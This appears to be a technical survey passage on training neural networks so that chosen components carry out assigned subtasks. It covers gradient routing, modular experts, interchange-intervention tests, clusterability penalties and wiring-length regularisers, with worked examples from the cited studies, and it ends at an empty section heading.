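# Training neural networks so that each component carries out a prespecified subtask

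## What it means to assign a job to part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values automatically from examples. Developers choose the network's size, its training data and the outputs they want from it, but training usually determines which part does what. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

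Some research aims to let the designer, rather than the training process, decide what a given part of a network does. Before training, the designer picks a component, such as a neuron, a layer or a block of parameters, and assigns it a subtask, such as storing what the model knows about virology or computing an intermediate sum. If all the virology knowledge is in one component, a developer can delete it from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for vetted laboratories. An auditor who knows which component computes what also has somewhere to look when the model misbehaves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that ordinary training neglects a system's internal mechanisms, and that these mechanisms determine whether its goals carry over reliably to situations outside its training data.

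### Training, and the parts of a transformer

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is near zero when the model gave that token a high probability, and it grows as the probability falls. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many batches of examples. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, starts at the loss and works backwards through the network. Several methods for assigning subtasks block the gradient from reaching some of the parameters during this backward pass.

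Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list is 768 numbers long. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

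$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. The term Attn is the sum of several attention heads working side by side. A head moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's original length. Each number in the middle is the activation of one MLP neuron. Because every head and MLP adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can drop or replace a single term and leave the rest of the formula standing, which makes it practical to speak of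 "parts" at all.

### Why ordinary training leaves the division of labour open

The loss depends only on the output, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss even if they work differently inside. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps.

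They also examined the effect of this freedom in a simple case, fine-tuning GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it did so perfectly. A person would probably add the first two and then the third, but the training did not require any particular intermediate sum. Up to layer 4 the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, X+Y described its internal state better than Y+Z or X+Z did, probably because a transformer processing Y has access to X but not to Z, which comes later. Yet none of these partial sums fitted any of the middle layers more than partly, and the network seems to represent different quantities for different inputs.

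A network may also need to represent more features of its input than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores features as directions in the space of activations that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. Even in a plane, which has only two perpendicular directions, three features can be stored 120 degrees apart. This causes some interference, which does little harm if two of the features seldom occur together. Individual neurons then help represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whatever the cause, a designer who wants a neuron to do only one job cannot rely on training to prevent it from doing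 others.

### What a designer can fix

The least a designer can specify is the network's structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers did not assign any neuron a job, but they could still trace how one model closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron becomes active at any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value forward.

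A designer can go further and specify which data train which part of the network. Gradient routing (Cloud et al.) does this by masking gradients so that chosen examples update only chosen parameters. The designer decides which component learns a subject but does not specify how the component will handle it.

The most demanding approach is to specify the function itself. The designer writes down an intermediate quantity and trains a given component to hold it and pass it to the right places. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this with a diagram of the variables in a computation and how each depends on the others. The designer also specifies the function in concept bottlenecks (layers whose units must stand for named concepts) and compiled transformers (whose weights come from a program instead of data).

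Whether people can read a part of a network is a separate question from whether somebody chose its job. The quote-detecting neuron is readable, but Gao and colleagues found it after training, and a second training run might well put the same job elsewhere. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model a separate 49.2-million-parameter module for each of four subjects, including virology. They know what each module is for and can remove it, but that doesn't tell them how it works. This may be enough for access control, but it isn't enough for an audit of the model's reasoning.

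### Testing whether a component does its job

Suppose a designer wants a network to compute x+y+z for digits from 0 to 9, with one component holding x+y. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this task to explain how to check whether a component plays that role. Consider two networks with the same three hidden units, where the first holds x+y, the second x+y+z and the third z. Network A, from the paper's appendix, outputs the value of the second unit. Network B, a variant for comparison, outputs the sum of the first and third. Only B uses the first unit, but both networks give the right answer on every input, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them.

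**Probing** means training a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property from a component's activations. A probe for x+y on the first unit succeeds perfectly in both networks. This shows only that the unit's activations contain the information. A powerful probe may not show even that, since it could do the addition itself from activations that hold x and y separately. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

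Language models, not just toy networks, can hold information in places where it does not affect their answers. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge the logical relation between two sentences, then looked for where it stored the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases. Using probes, they found this information at nearly every location they tried, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer.

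**Ablation** means switching a component off by setting it to zero or to its average value. On the input (1,2,3), zeroing the first unit leaves network A's output at 6 but drops network B's to 3, so B needs that unit. Zeroing B's third unit, which holds z, also gives 3, so ablation on this input cannot distinguish the two units' jobs. Unchanged performance is even weaker evidence. It does not prove that a component was idle because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a network may have redundant routes to the same answer. One can also ablate everything except the chosen components to test whether they suffice. Gao and colleagues did both. Freezing every node outside the circuit at its average preserved performance on the task, while ablating the few nodes in the circuit severely damaged it.

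An **interchange intervention** is a stricter test. The designer runs the network on a source input, (4,5,6), and records the component's value, here 4+5=9. The designer then runs the network on a base input, (1,2,3), which normally gives 6, while holding the component at 9. If the component represents x+y, the output should be 9+3=12. Network B gives 12. Network A still gives 6, because nothing downstream depends on its first unit. If the designer had chosen A's second unit by mistake, the output would have been 15, a sign that this unit also carries z.

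Formally, write $N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the network's output on base $a$ when location $L$ has the value it takes on source $a'$, and $C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the output of the designer's intended algorithm after the same swap in its variable $S$. The component plays the stated role if

$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every pair of inputs. The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs; on larger tasks researchers test a sample.

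The measure detects faults that don't show up in the network's ordinary outputs. In *Inducing Causal Structure*, a small network computes the logical AND of two inputs $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1. One unit should stand for $p$ but holds $0.45p+0.05q$, and the other should stand for $q$ but holds $0.05p+0.5q$. The network outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1, which is correct on all four inputs. Suppose the base input is (1,1) and the first unit's value is replaced with its value from (1,0). Since $p$ is 1 in both inputs, the output should stay "true". But the first unit also depends on $q$, so its value drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The sum is then 0.45+0.55, which is exactly 1, and the output changes to "false". Over all pairs of inputs, the accuracy is 81.25%.

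Interchange interventions can also only test a role that somebody has already written down, and a swap can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. The quantity of interest may also be spread over many neurons. For that case, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes applying a reversible change of coordinates to the activations, swapping along the new axes, and then changing back. But somebody has to find those coordinates, and the search can find a match too easily. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal diagram. Assigning the component before training removes much of the freedom to choose a mapping, because the designer has already specified where the network must represent x+y.

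### What the constraint costs

Any restriction on how a network is organized can make it worse at its task. The capability drop is how much worse a constrained model's loss or benchmark score is than that of an unconstrained baseline trained with the same data and compute. If the constrained model had more of either, the extra training could hide the drop.

Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, since late in training a small improvement can take a great deal of compute. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into compute. They record the baseline's loss on a dataset $D$ as training proceeds and fit a curve $L_D(s)$ to it, where $s$ is the number of steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached any particular loss. If $\ell(M,D)$ is the final loss of model $M$ on that data, the compute ratio is

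$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{baseline}},D)\big)}$$

A ratio of 0.9 means that the constrained model's final loss matches the baseline's loss after 90% of its training. The same gap in loss gives a lower ratio when the baseline improves more slowly. If the baseline's loss is proportional to $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the amount of training, a constrained model whose final loss is 1% higher has a ratio of about 0.91. If the loss is proportional to $s^{-0.05}$, the ratio is about 0.82. Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.94 on general material in their 26-million-parameter model of children's stories. For data whose effects the designer wants to remove, a low ratio is better.

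In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also measure the penalty in compute. They found that confining biology knowledge to a removable part of a 254-million-parameter model slowed its training on general knowledge by 6%. An average like this can still hide a large loss on one skill, so benchmark scores remain useful alongside it.

### Small models and large ones

Much of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use, and not all effects change in the same direction as models grow. Shilov and colleagues found that less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as they increased model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but they caution that these are still small models. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models had a better tradeoff between capability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond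 tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains unsolved.

Results from small networks may not carry over to larger ones, partly because the mechanism can change. In a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads, two kinds of head are enough to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. One writes each token's identity into the next position, and the other uses that information to find what followed B last time. Barez and colleagues report that larger models follow the same principle but use a more complex mechanism. They find reasonable support for the idea that different models arrive at similar algorithms, but much less for the idea that their internal representations are the same. A larger network may also have more spare capacity to duplicate an assigned function elsewhere, which a test on a small network would not reveal.

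Training models of several sizes is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and could afford only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

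## Separate modules left to find their own jobs

The simplest way to encourage a division of labour is to build a network from separate modules and train it on correct final answers, without assigning subtasks to the modules. Researchers have tried this since about 1990, mostly with small networks, but separating the modules has seldom been enough to make them specialise. They specialised well when there were only a few subtasks and the network received a signal identifying the current one. It also helped if the modules had different inputs, could exchange very little information, or were too small to take on each other's subtasks.

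### Competing experts

Jacobs, Jordan and Barto published an early test in 1991, in which several networks competed to learn two visual tasks, identifying an object ("what") and locating it ("where"). Jacobs and Jordan applied a revised design to the same tasks in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. Today's mixture-of-experts language models descend from that design.

The design has several expert networks and a gating network, or gate, which gives each expert $i$ a weight $g_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs $y_i$. Training maximises

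$$\ln \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\lVert y^*-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct output and $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly an expert's credit falls as its error grows. The formula compares each expert's own output with the correct one, which makes the experts rivals. The learning signal for expert $i$ is its error multiplied by its share of the total credit:

$$h_i=\frac{g_i\, e^{-\lVert y^*-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\lVert y^*-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_j^2}}$$

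Suppose two experts have equal weights and $\sigma = 1$, and their squared errors are 0.2 and 8. The better expert's share is 0.98 and the other's is 0.02, so the worse expert learns very little from this example. Training also moves each $g_i$ towards $h_i$, which gives the better expert more weight on similar examples.

In the experiment, one of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina. One expert had 36 hidden units (neurons between input and output), one had 18 and one had none. A network without hidden units can do the "where" task, so the most efficient split gives "where" to the expert with none and "what" to one of the others. Jacobs and Jordan report that training always arrived at this split. They also trained six experts to move a simulated robot arm carrying various loads. The gate received a label for each load but not its mass, and the experts still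 divided the loads into groups such as light, medium and heavy.

These results depend on the gate's input. In the visual experiment, the gate received only a signal indicating which task to perform, so it could divide the examples only by task. Nowlan and Hinton (1990) used the same architecture to recognise vowels and found that the gate's input strongly influenced how the examples were divided. A designer who supplies the task signal has already separated the subtasks by hand, and training only has to match them to experts.

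### Modules with names

Neural module networks, which Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, build more of the designer's plan into the structure. A parser turns each question or statement into a small program, and the program determines which modules run and in what order. "All the dogs are black" becomes

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

To pick out the black dogs in an image, `find` should mark every dog and `filter` should keep the black ones. But training usually corrects only the final answer, so the modules may learn to do something else.

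*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the modules did what their names suggest. The model judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images, and the researchers supplied the correct programs so that parsing errors could not affect the result. Each module assigned a probability to every candidate box around an object. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers scored the match with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong selections and omissions. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the candidate boxes missed some objects.

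The basic model judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, it gave the right answer even though `find` missed a dog, because `find` had taken over part of `filter`'s job.

Subramanian and colleagues made three changes. First, they replaced the original `count` module, which had access to the image features and so could do the work of the modules before it. The new module had fewer than 300 parameters and used only the boxes and their probabilities, which raised the score to 0.28. Second, they gave each module only its own part of the sentence, without the surrounding words. In a transformer, the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, so `find` could pick out the red cars itself, making `filter` unnecessary. Third, they pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset with labelled boxes.

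Together, the three changes brought the score to 0.47 and accuracy to 68.7%, against 71.7% for a comparable network without modules. The score for `find` rose from 0.12 to 0.52, but the score for `relocate`, which had no labels of its own, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. So the modules still fell well short of doing what their names describe, even after the researchers gave up 2.5 points of accuracy.

The tradeoff was better in a second model, which answered questions about written passages. Training some module outputs directly made the modules more faithful to their names and slightly improved the answers, from 65.3 to 65.7 on the task's own scale. In another test, the model was trained on questions involving maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions involving minimums and "less than". The extra supervision raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3. The image models showed no such benefit,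 and the least faithful one tended to perform best on new kinds of program.

Adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also made the other modules perform the subtasks they were named for less faithfully. Whenever the parser chose this shortcut, the more interpretable modules got no training.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

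Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, removed the complications of language and asked how far apart two modules must be before their functions separate. Their network has two modules of 25 neurons, each of which sees one handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the correct output is the first module's digit. Otherwise it is the second module's. For 0 and 3 the answer is 3. (The network must also output the digit that is not the answer, which balances the training data.)

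The task has an obvious modular solution. Each module recognises its own digit and only needs to send the other module one bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist. They measured structural separation with $Q$, a standard index that compares the connections inside modules with the number expected from random wiring. For this network

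$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ is 0 with all 625 possible links in each direction and 0.5 with none. Network scientists would regard a network with a $Q$ of 0.4 as very modular, but it still has about 70 links in each direction to carry one bit.

One of their three measures of specialisation uses a probe to read each digit from one module's activations, and rescales the probe's accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. If the probe reads a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 46% of the time, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, and the module's specialisation is the difference, 0.5. The second measure is how much harder it is to read each digit from the two modules together when one is masked. The third compares a module's activations across inputs that share one digit.

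Specialisation was weak on all three measures even above $Q=0.4$ and rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. At $Q=0.49$, for instance, only about 1% of the possible links remain, about six in each direction. Accuracy on the task also fell as the researchers removed links.

The low scores show that a designer could not have relied on dividing the network into modules to keep the two digits separate. They don't prove that both modules were doing both jobs, since a module may hold information that the network never uses.

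Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions to find out what encourages specialisation:

- **Inputs.** Modules specialised more when each saw only its own digit. When both saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on module size, and appeared once a module was too small to recognise both.
- **Data.** Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because knowing one then revealed the other. It was stronger when each module had its own set of letters to recognise.
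- **Outputs.** A shared output layer helped, as did a narrow layer of five neurons before the output. With separate outputs, one module often ended up making all the decisions, and so needed to know both digits.

Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input, so tests a few steps apart can give different results. When the modules had many links, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate.

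### Modules compared with a known division of labour

The digit task has only two subtasks. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) examined what happens as the number grows. They generated data from known rules, so they knew the ideal division of labour in advance. In the simplest version, each example contains two random inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names one of $R$ rules. The answer is $\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$, with different coefficients for each rule. Every modular network had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32. They trained about 20,000 models of four kinds, using simple feedforward, attention-based and recurrent modules.

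| Model | What decides how much each module contributes |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing: there is one large network |
| Modular | The modules themselves, from the inputs and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned gate that sees only the rule label |
| GT-Modular | The researchers, who give each rule its own module |

The models with the correct division built in usually performed best and learned faster, especially when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks generally beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and monolithic networks were sometimes better when there were few rules. The ordinary modular networks could have represented the correct division, but they did not learn it when trained on final answers.

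One common failure was collapse, in which some modules go unused while others handle several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case as

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the activity. If four modules each take a quarter of the work, the value is 0. If one is never active, it is 1. Collapse became worse as the number of rules increased, and so did specialisation. Restricting the gate to the rule label reduced collapse, but improved specialisation only marginally.

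Forcing the modules to share the work equally would prevent collapse, and Mittal and colleagues suggest this kind of load balancing as one possible remedy. But it wouldn't ensure that the modules do different jobs, since a network that activated its modules at random would also avoid collapse without any specialisation.

A gate given the rule label did poorly here, whereas a gate given the task signal always found the best split for Jacobs and Jordan. Several differences might explain this. Jacobs and Jordan's problem had only two tasks, and their experts differed in ways that suited them to one or the other. Their training formula also scored each expert separately, whereas Mittal and colleagues trained on the error of the blended output, which encourages less competition between modules. Neither study isolates these differences, so it isn't clear which matters most.

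Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem theoretically. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, they analysed how linear modules learn, then confirmed their results on nonlinear networks and more complex data. They point out that a modular design guarantees that modules can be combined, but not that they will specialise.

### Subtasks inside undivided networks

A network might develop separate parts for separate functions even without built-in modules, though building them in doesn't guarantee it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to look for such parts. They freeze a trained network's weights and train a mask that keeps or removes each one, with a penalty for every weight it keeps. If they train the mask only on addition problems, the weights it keeps should be the ones the network needs for addition.

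They applied this to networks that either add or multiply two numbers and keep the last two digits of the result. The two operations used the same inputs and outputs. The operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so they were partly separate. With the addition mask in place, a feedforward network tended to add even when the input called for multiplication.

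In another experiment, researchers trained networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks could have used one adder for both sums, but they learned addition twice. When the researchers removed the weights needed for $a+b$ from a recurrent network, its accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, while its accuracy on $c+d$ stayed at 100%. For a feedforward network, the accuracies were 20% and 94%. The location of the inputs and outputs mattered more than the similarity of the operations, which fits Béna and Goodman's finding that separate inputs encourage specialisation.

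Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, using the same weights that transform the data. Duplication is a serious problem for a designer who wants to remove a capability, because deleting the weights that perform a function in one context may leave another copy intact.

Separation is not automatic even in very simple cases. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, trained networks on a logical function with four inputs and four outputs, where two outputs depend only on one pair of inputs and the other two only on the other pair. To see which inputs were strongly connected to which outputs, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them. Networks with one hidden layer separated the pairs, but those with two or three did not. Pruning the deeper networks,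 by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining, separated the pairs in those too. The deeper networks had already learned the function perfectly before pruning, so their paths from irrelevant inputs must have been inactive or have cancelled one another out.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) found more separation in larger networks. In one task, a network sees four images and must pick the odd one out. Three show a shape that is inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks one of these conditions. The researchers trained a mask to find a subnetwork that detects "inside". They tested this subnetwork, and the network without it, on cases that depended on "inside" and on cases that depended on "touching".

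In ResNet50, an image network, and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, each subnetwork generally did better on its own subtask than on the other, and removing it hurt its own subtask more. The degree of separation varied. When the task combined counting shapes with detecting whether they touched, ResNet50 had a small, removable subnetwork for contact, but its computation of number was more spread out. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the image networks.

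Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask may create a function as well as find one. Lepori and colleagues therefore ran the same search on randomly initialised networks. In three cases, including the one for number, the results for the trained network were not significantly different from those for a random one. The other results passed this check, so ordinary training sometimes separates subtasks without any modular design. A designer who finds separate functions in a modular network would need to compare it with an undivided one before attributing the separation to the modular design.

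## Penalties that favour clustered and short connections

Instead of building separate modules, a designer can encourage an undivided network to form them during training, usually by adding a regulariser, a term in the loss that penalises some property of the weights. Some regularisers penalise strong connections between groups of neurons or between neurons that are far apart. In small networks, these can produce clear clusters with a modest loss of performance, but training still mostly determines what each cluster does.

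### Measuring how tangled a network is

To measure tangling, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each weight is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value. An algorithm looks for $k$ clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with little connecting them, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the result:

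$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the lines leaving cluster $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strength of all lines at each of its neurons, so a line between two neurons in the cluster counts twice. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. With 12 clusters, fully connected networks with random starting weights had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, so this share averaged about 86%.

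A few very large weights can make a network look clustered by accident. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. Trained networks were often more clusterable than their shuffled copies, especially if they had been pruned or trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

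Learning seems to cause some of this clusterability. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, trained networks on random images with random labels. After pruning, all the networks that memorised the labels were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while most of those that failed to learn were not. Even networks trained on real images remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

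Filan and colleagues then trained small digit classifiers to be clusterable. They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix computed from the weights. These eigenvalues approach zero as the graph gets closer to separating into two, three and four pieces, respectively. The table shows averages over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
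|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

With pruning, the penalty reduced the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and about 46% of a cluster's connection strength still led outside it. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the weights made the networks more clusterable. The lower n-cut must therefore have come from the mix of large and small weights, not their arrangement. The n-cut can also be misleading in other ways, as any proxy can when training optimises it. In some networks trained with a different penalty, it fell almost to zero only because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest.

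A method that needs less computation changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which kept the average weight size the same. Fully connected networks became more clusterable without losing accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

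### Blocks with boundaries chosen in advance

A designer may want to know before training where the clusters will be. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into $k$ equal blocks and pair each input block with an output block. Their clusterability measure is the share of squared weight that stays within the pairs:

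$$C=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^2\cdot\mathbb{I}_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}^2}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_{ij}$ is 1 if neurons $i$ and $j$ belong to the same pair of blocks and 0 otherwise. Take four inputs, four outputs and two blocks:

$$W=\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc}2&1&1&0\\1&2&0&1\\\hline 0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{array}\right)$$

The top-left and bottom-right blocks each contribute $4+1+1+4=10$. The four crossing weights contribute 1 each, so $C=20/24$, or 0.83. If a single crossing weight of 4 replaced those four weights of 1, $C$ would fall to $20/36$, or 0.56. Because the weights are squared, one strong link between blocks lowers $C$ much more than several weak ones of the same total weight.

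The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}-\lambda\mathcal{L}_{C}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets how much clustering matters. With the minus sign, $\mathcal{L}_C$ has to stand for $C$ itself, so that a higher $C$ lowers the loss. Golechha and colleagues print a plus sign in their step-by-step recipe, which works only if $\mathcal{L}_C$ there means the negative of $C$.

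Ordinary training does not produce such blocks. The best two-way split of an image classifier gave a $C$ of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. For Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, $C$ was 0.24 with four blocks, no better than chance. Two rounds of fine-tuning with the penalty raised $C$ to 0.97.

The penalty did little harm to performance on small tasks. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly with every component completely split into blocks. For GPT-2 small, Golechha and colleagues measured how far they could raise $C$ in each layer before performance began to fall, but not how much it would fall if they raised $C$ further. The largest model, Gemma-1B, answered chemistry questions worse with the penalty than without it.

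Clustering made circuits smaller, which leaves an auditor with less to search. The researchers pruned the image classifiers down to the weights needed to recognise one class, such as ships or frogs. The circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one, with a range from 33% to 90% across the ten classes.

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a loss of capacity. The number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing features grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Splitting a layer into four isolated blocks gives it only four times as many directions as one block, far fewer than the whole layer had. Reducing the room for superposition in this way helps interpretation but may hurt a model that needs to represent many features.

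### Giving neurons positions

The neurons in a layer normally have no order, so swapping two of them, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties on weight size. In a brain, longer connections take up more space and use more energy. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) imitate this by penalising longer connections, a method they call brain-inspired modular training.

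They space the neurons of each layer evenly along a line and stack the layers. If $x$ and $x'$ are the horizontal positions of two connected neurons, each between 0 and 1, the length of the connection is

$$d=A\,|x-x'|+y_*$$

where $y_*$ is the distance between layers and $A$ sets the cost of sideways distance. With the values they used for several tasks, $A=2$ and $y_*=0.5$, a connection straight up costs 0.5 per unit of weight, and one from edge to edge costs 2.5. The full loss is

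$$\ell=\ell^{\text{pred}}+\lambda(\ell^w+\ell^b),\qquad \ell^w=\sum d\,|w|,\qquad \ell^b=\sum y_*|b|$$

where the $w$ are connection weights and the $b$ are biases, the constants added at each neuron. With $A=0$ this becomes the standard L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero wherever they are.

Gradient descent changes weights gradually and can get stuck with two closely linked neurons on opposite sides of a layer. To address this, about every 200 steps the training program takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with the neuron in its layer that would shorten the wiring most. These swaps don't change the network's output.

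The resulting diagrams can be easy to read. In one task, a network was trained to compute $y_1=x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2=(x_1+x_3)^3$, which share no inputs. It split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. In another task, a network was trained to compute the distance between two points, the square root of $(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2$. One layer ended up with a single active neuron, which closely tracked the sum under the root.

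Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three simpler classification and algebra tasks. Error on the formula tasks remained small, but it rose by about a quarter in the two-formula task and about elevenfold in the distance task, increases that a percentage of correct answers might not show.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method helps a program find circuits. The program used interchange interventions on a digit classifier, one neuron at a time, with a 3 as the base input and an 8 as the source. It kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. Because an 8 has closed loops where a 3 has gaps, these neurons should help detect circles. A second search compared 4 with 9 to look for a detector of straight lines.

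The circle circuit's output scores differed from the full network's by 1.27 on average, compared with 2.34 for a network trained with the plain L1 penalty and 8.94 for one with no penalty. For straight lines the gaps were 1.33, 1.38 and 7.12, and the difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer connections, and shorter ones added less. The search was only about 2% faster than in the unpenalised network. Swapping made training much slower and increased its memory use by roughly half. Nainani also warns that fitting a network into fewer neurons may force each to represent several unrelated features, so a small circuit could still be hard to understand.

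Neuroscientists have used similar penalties to study why brains are organised as they are. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) took a recurrent network, whose activations feed back into it, placed its neurons in a simulated space and penalised long connections. The network developed clusters and used less energy. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) lets the neurons move during training, and divides all distances by their average so that moving the neurons does not by itself change the overall strength of the penalty.

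Clusters can also form without positions or preset blocks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a penalty that multiplies two standard measures of weight size, the L1 and L2 norms. A simple network trained to reproduce its input developed separate clusters under this penalty, but not under either measure alone.

### Who chooses what each cluster does

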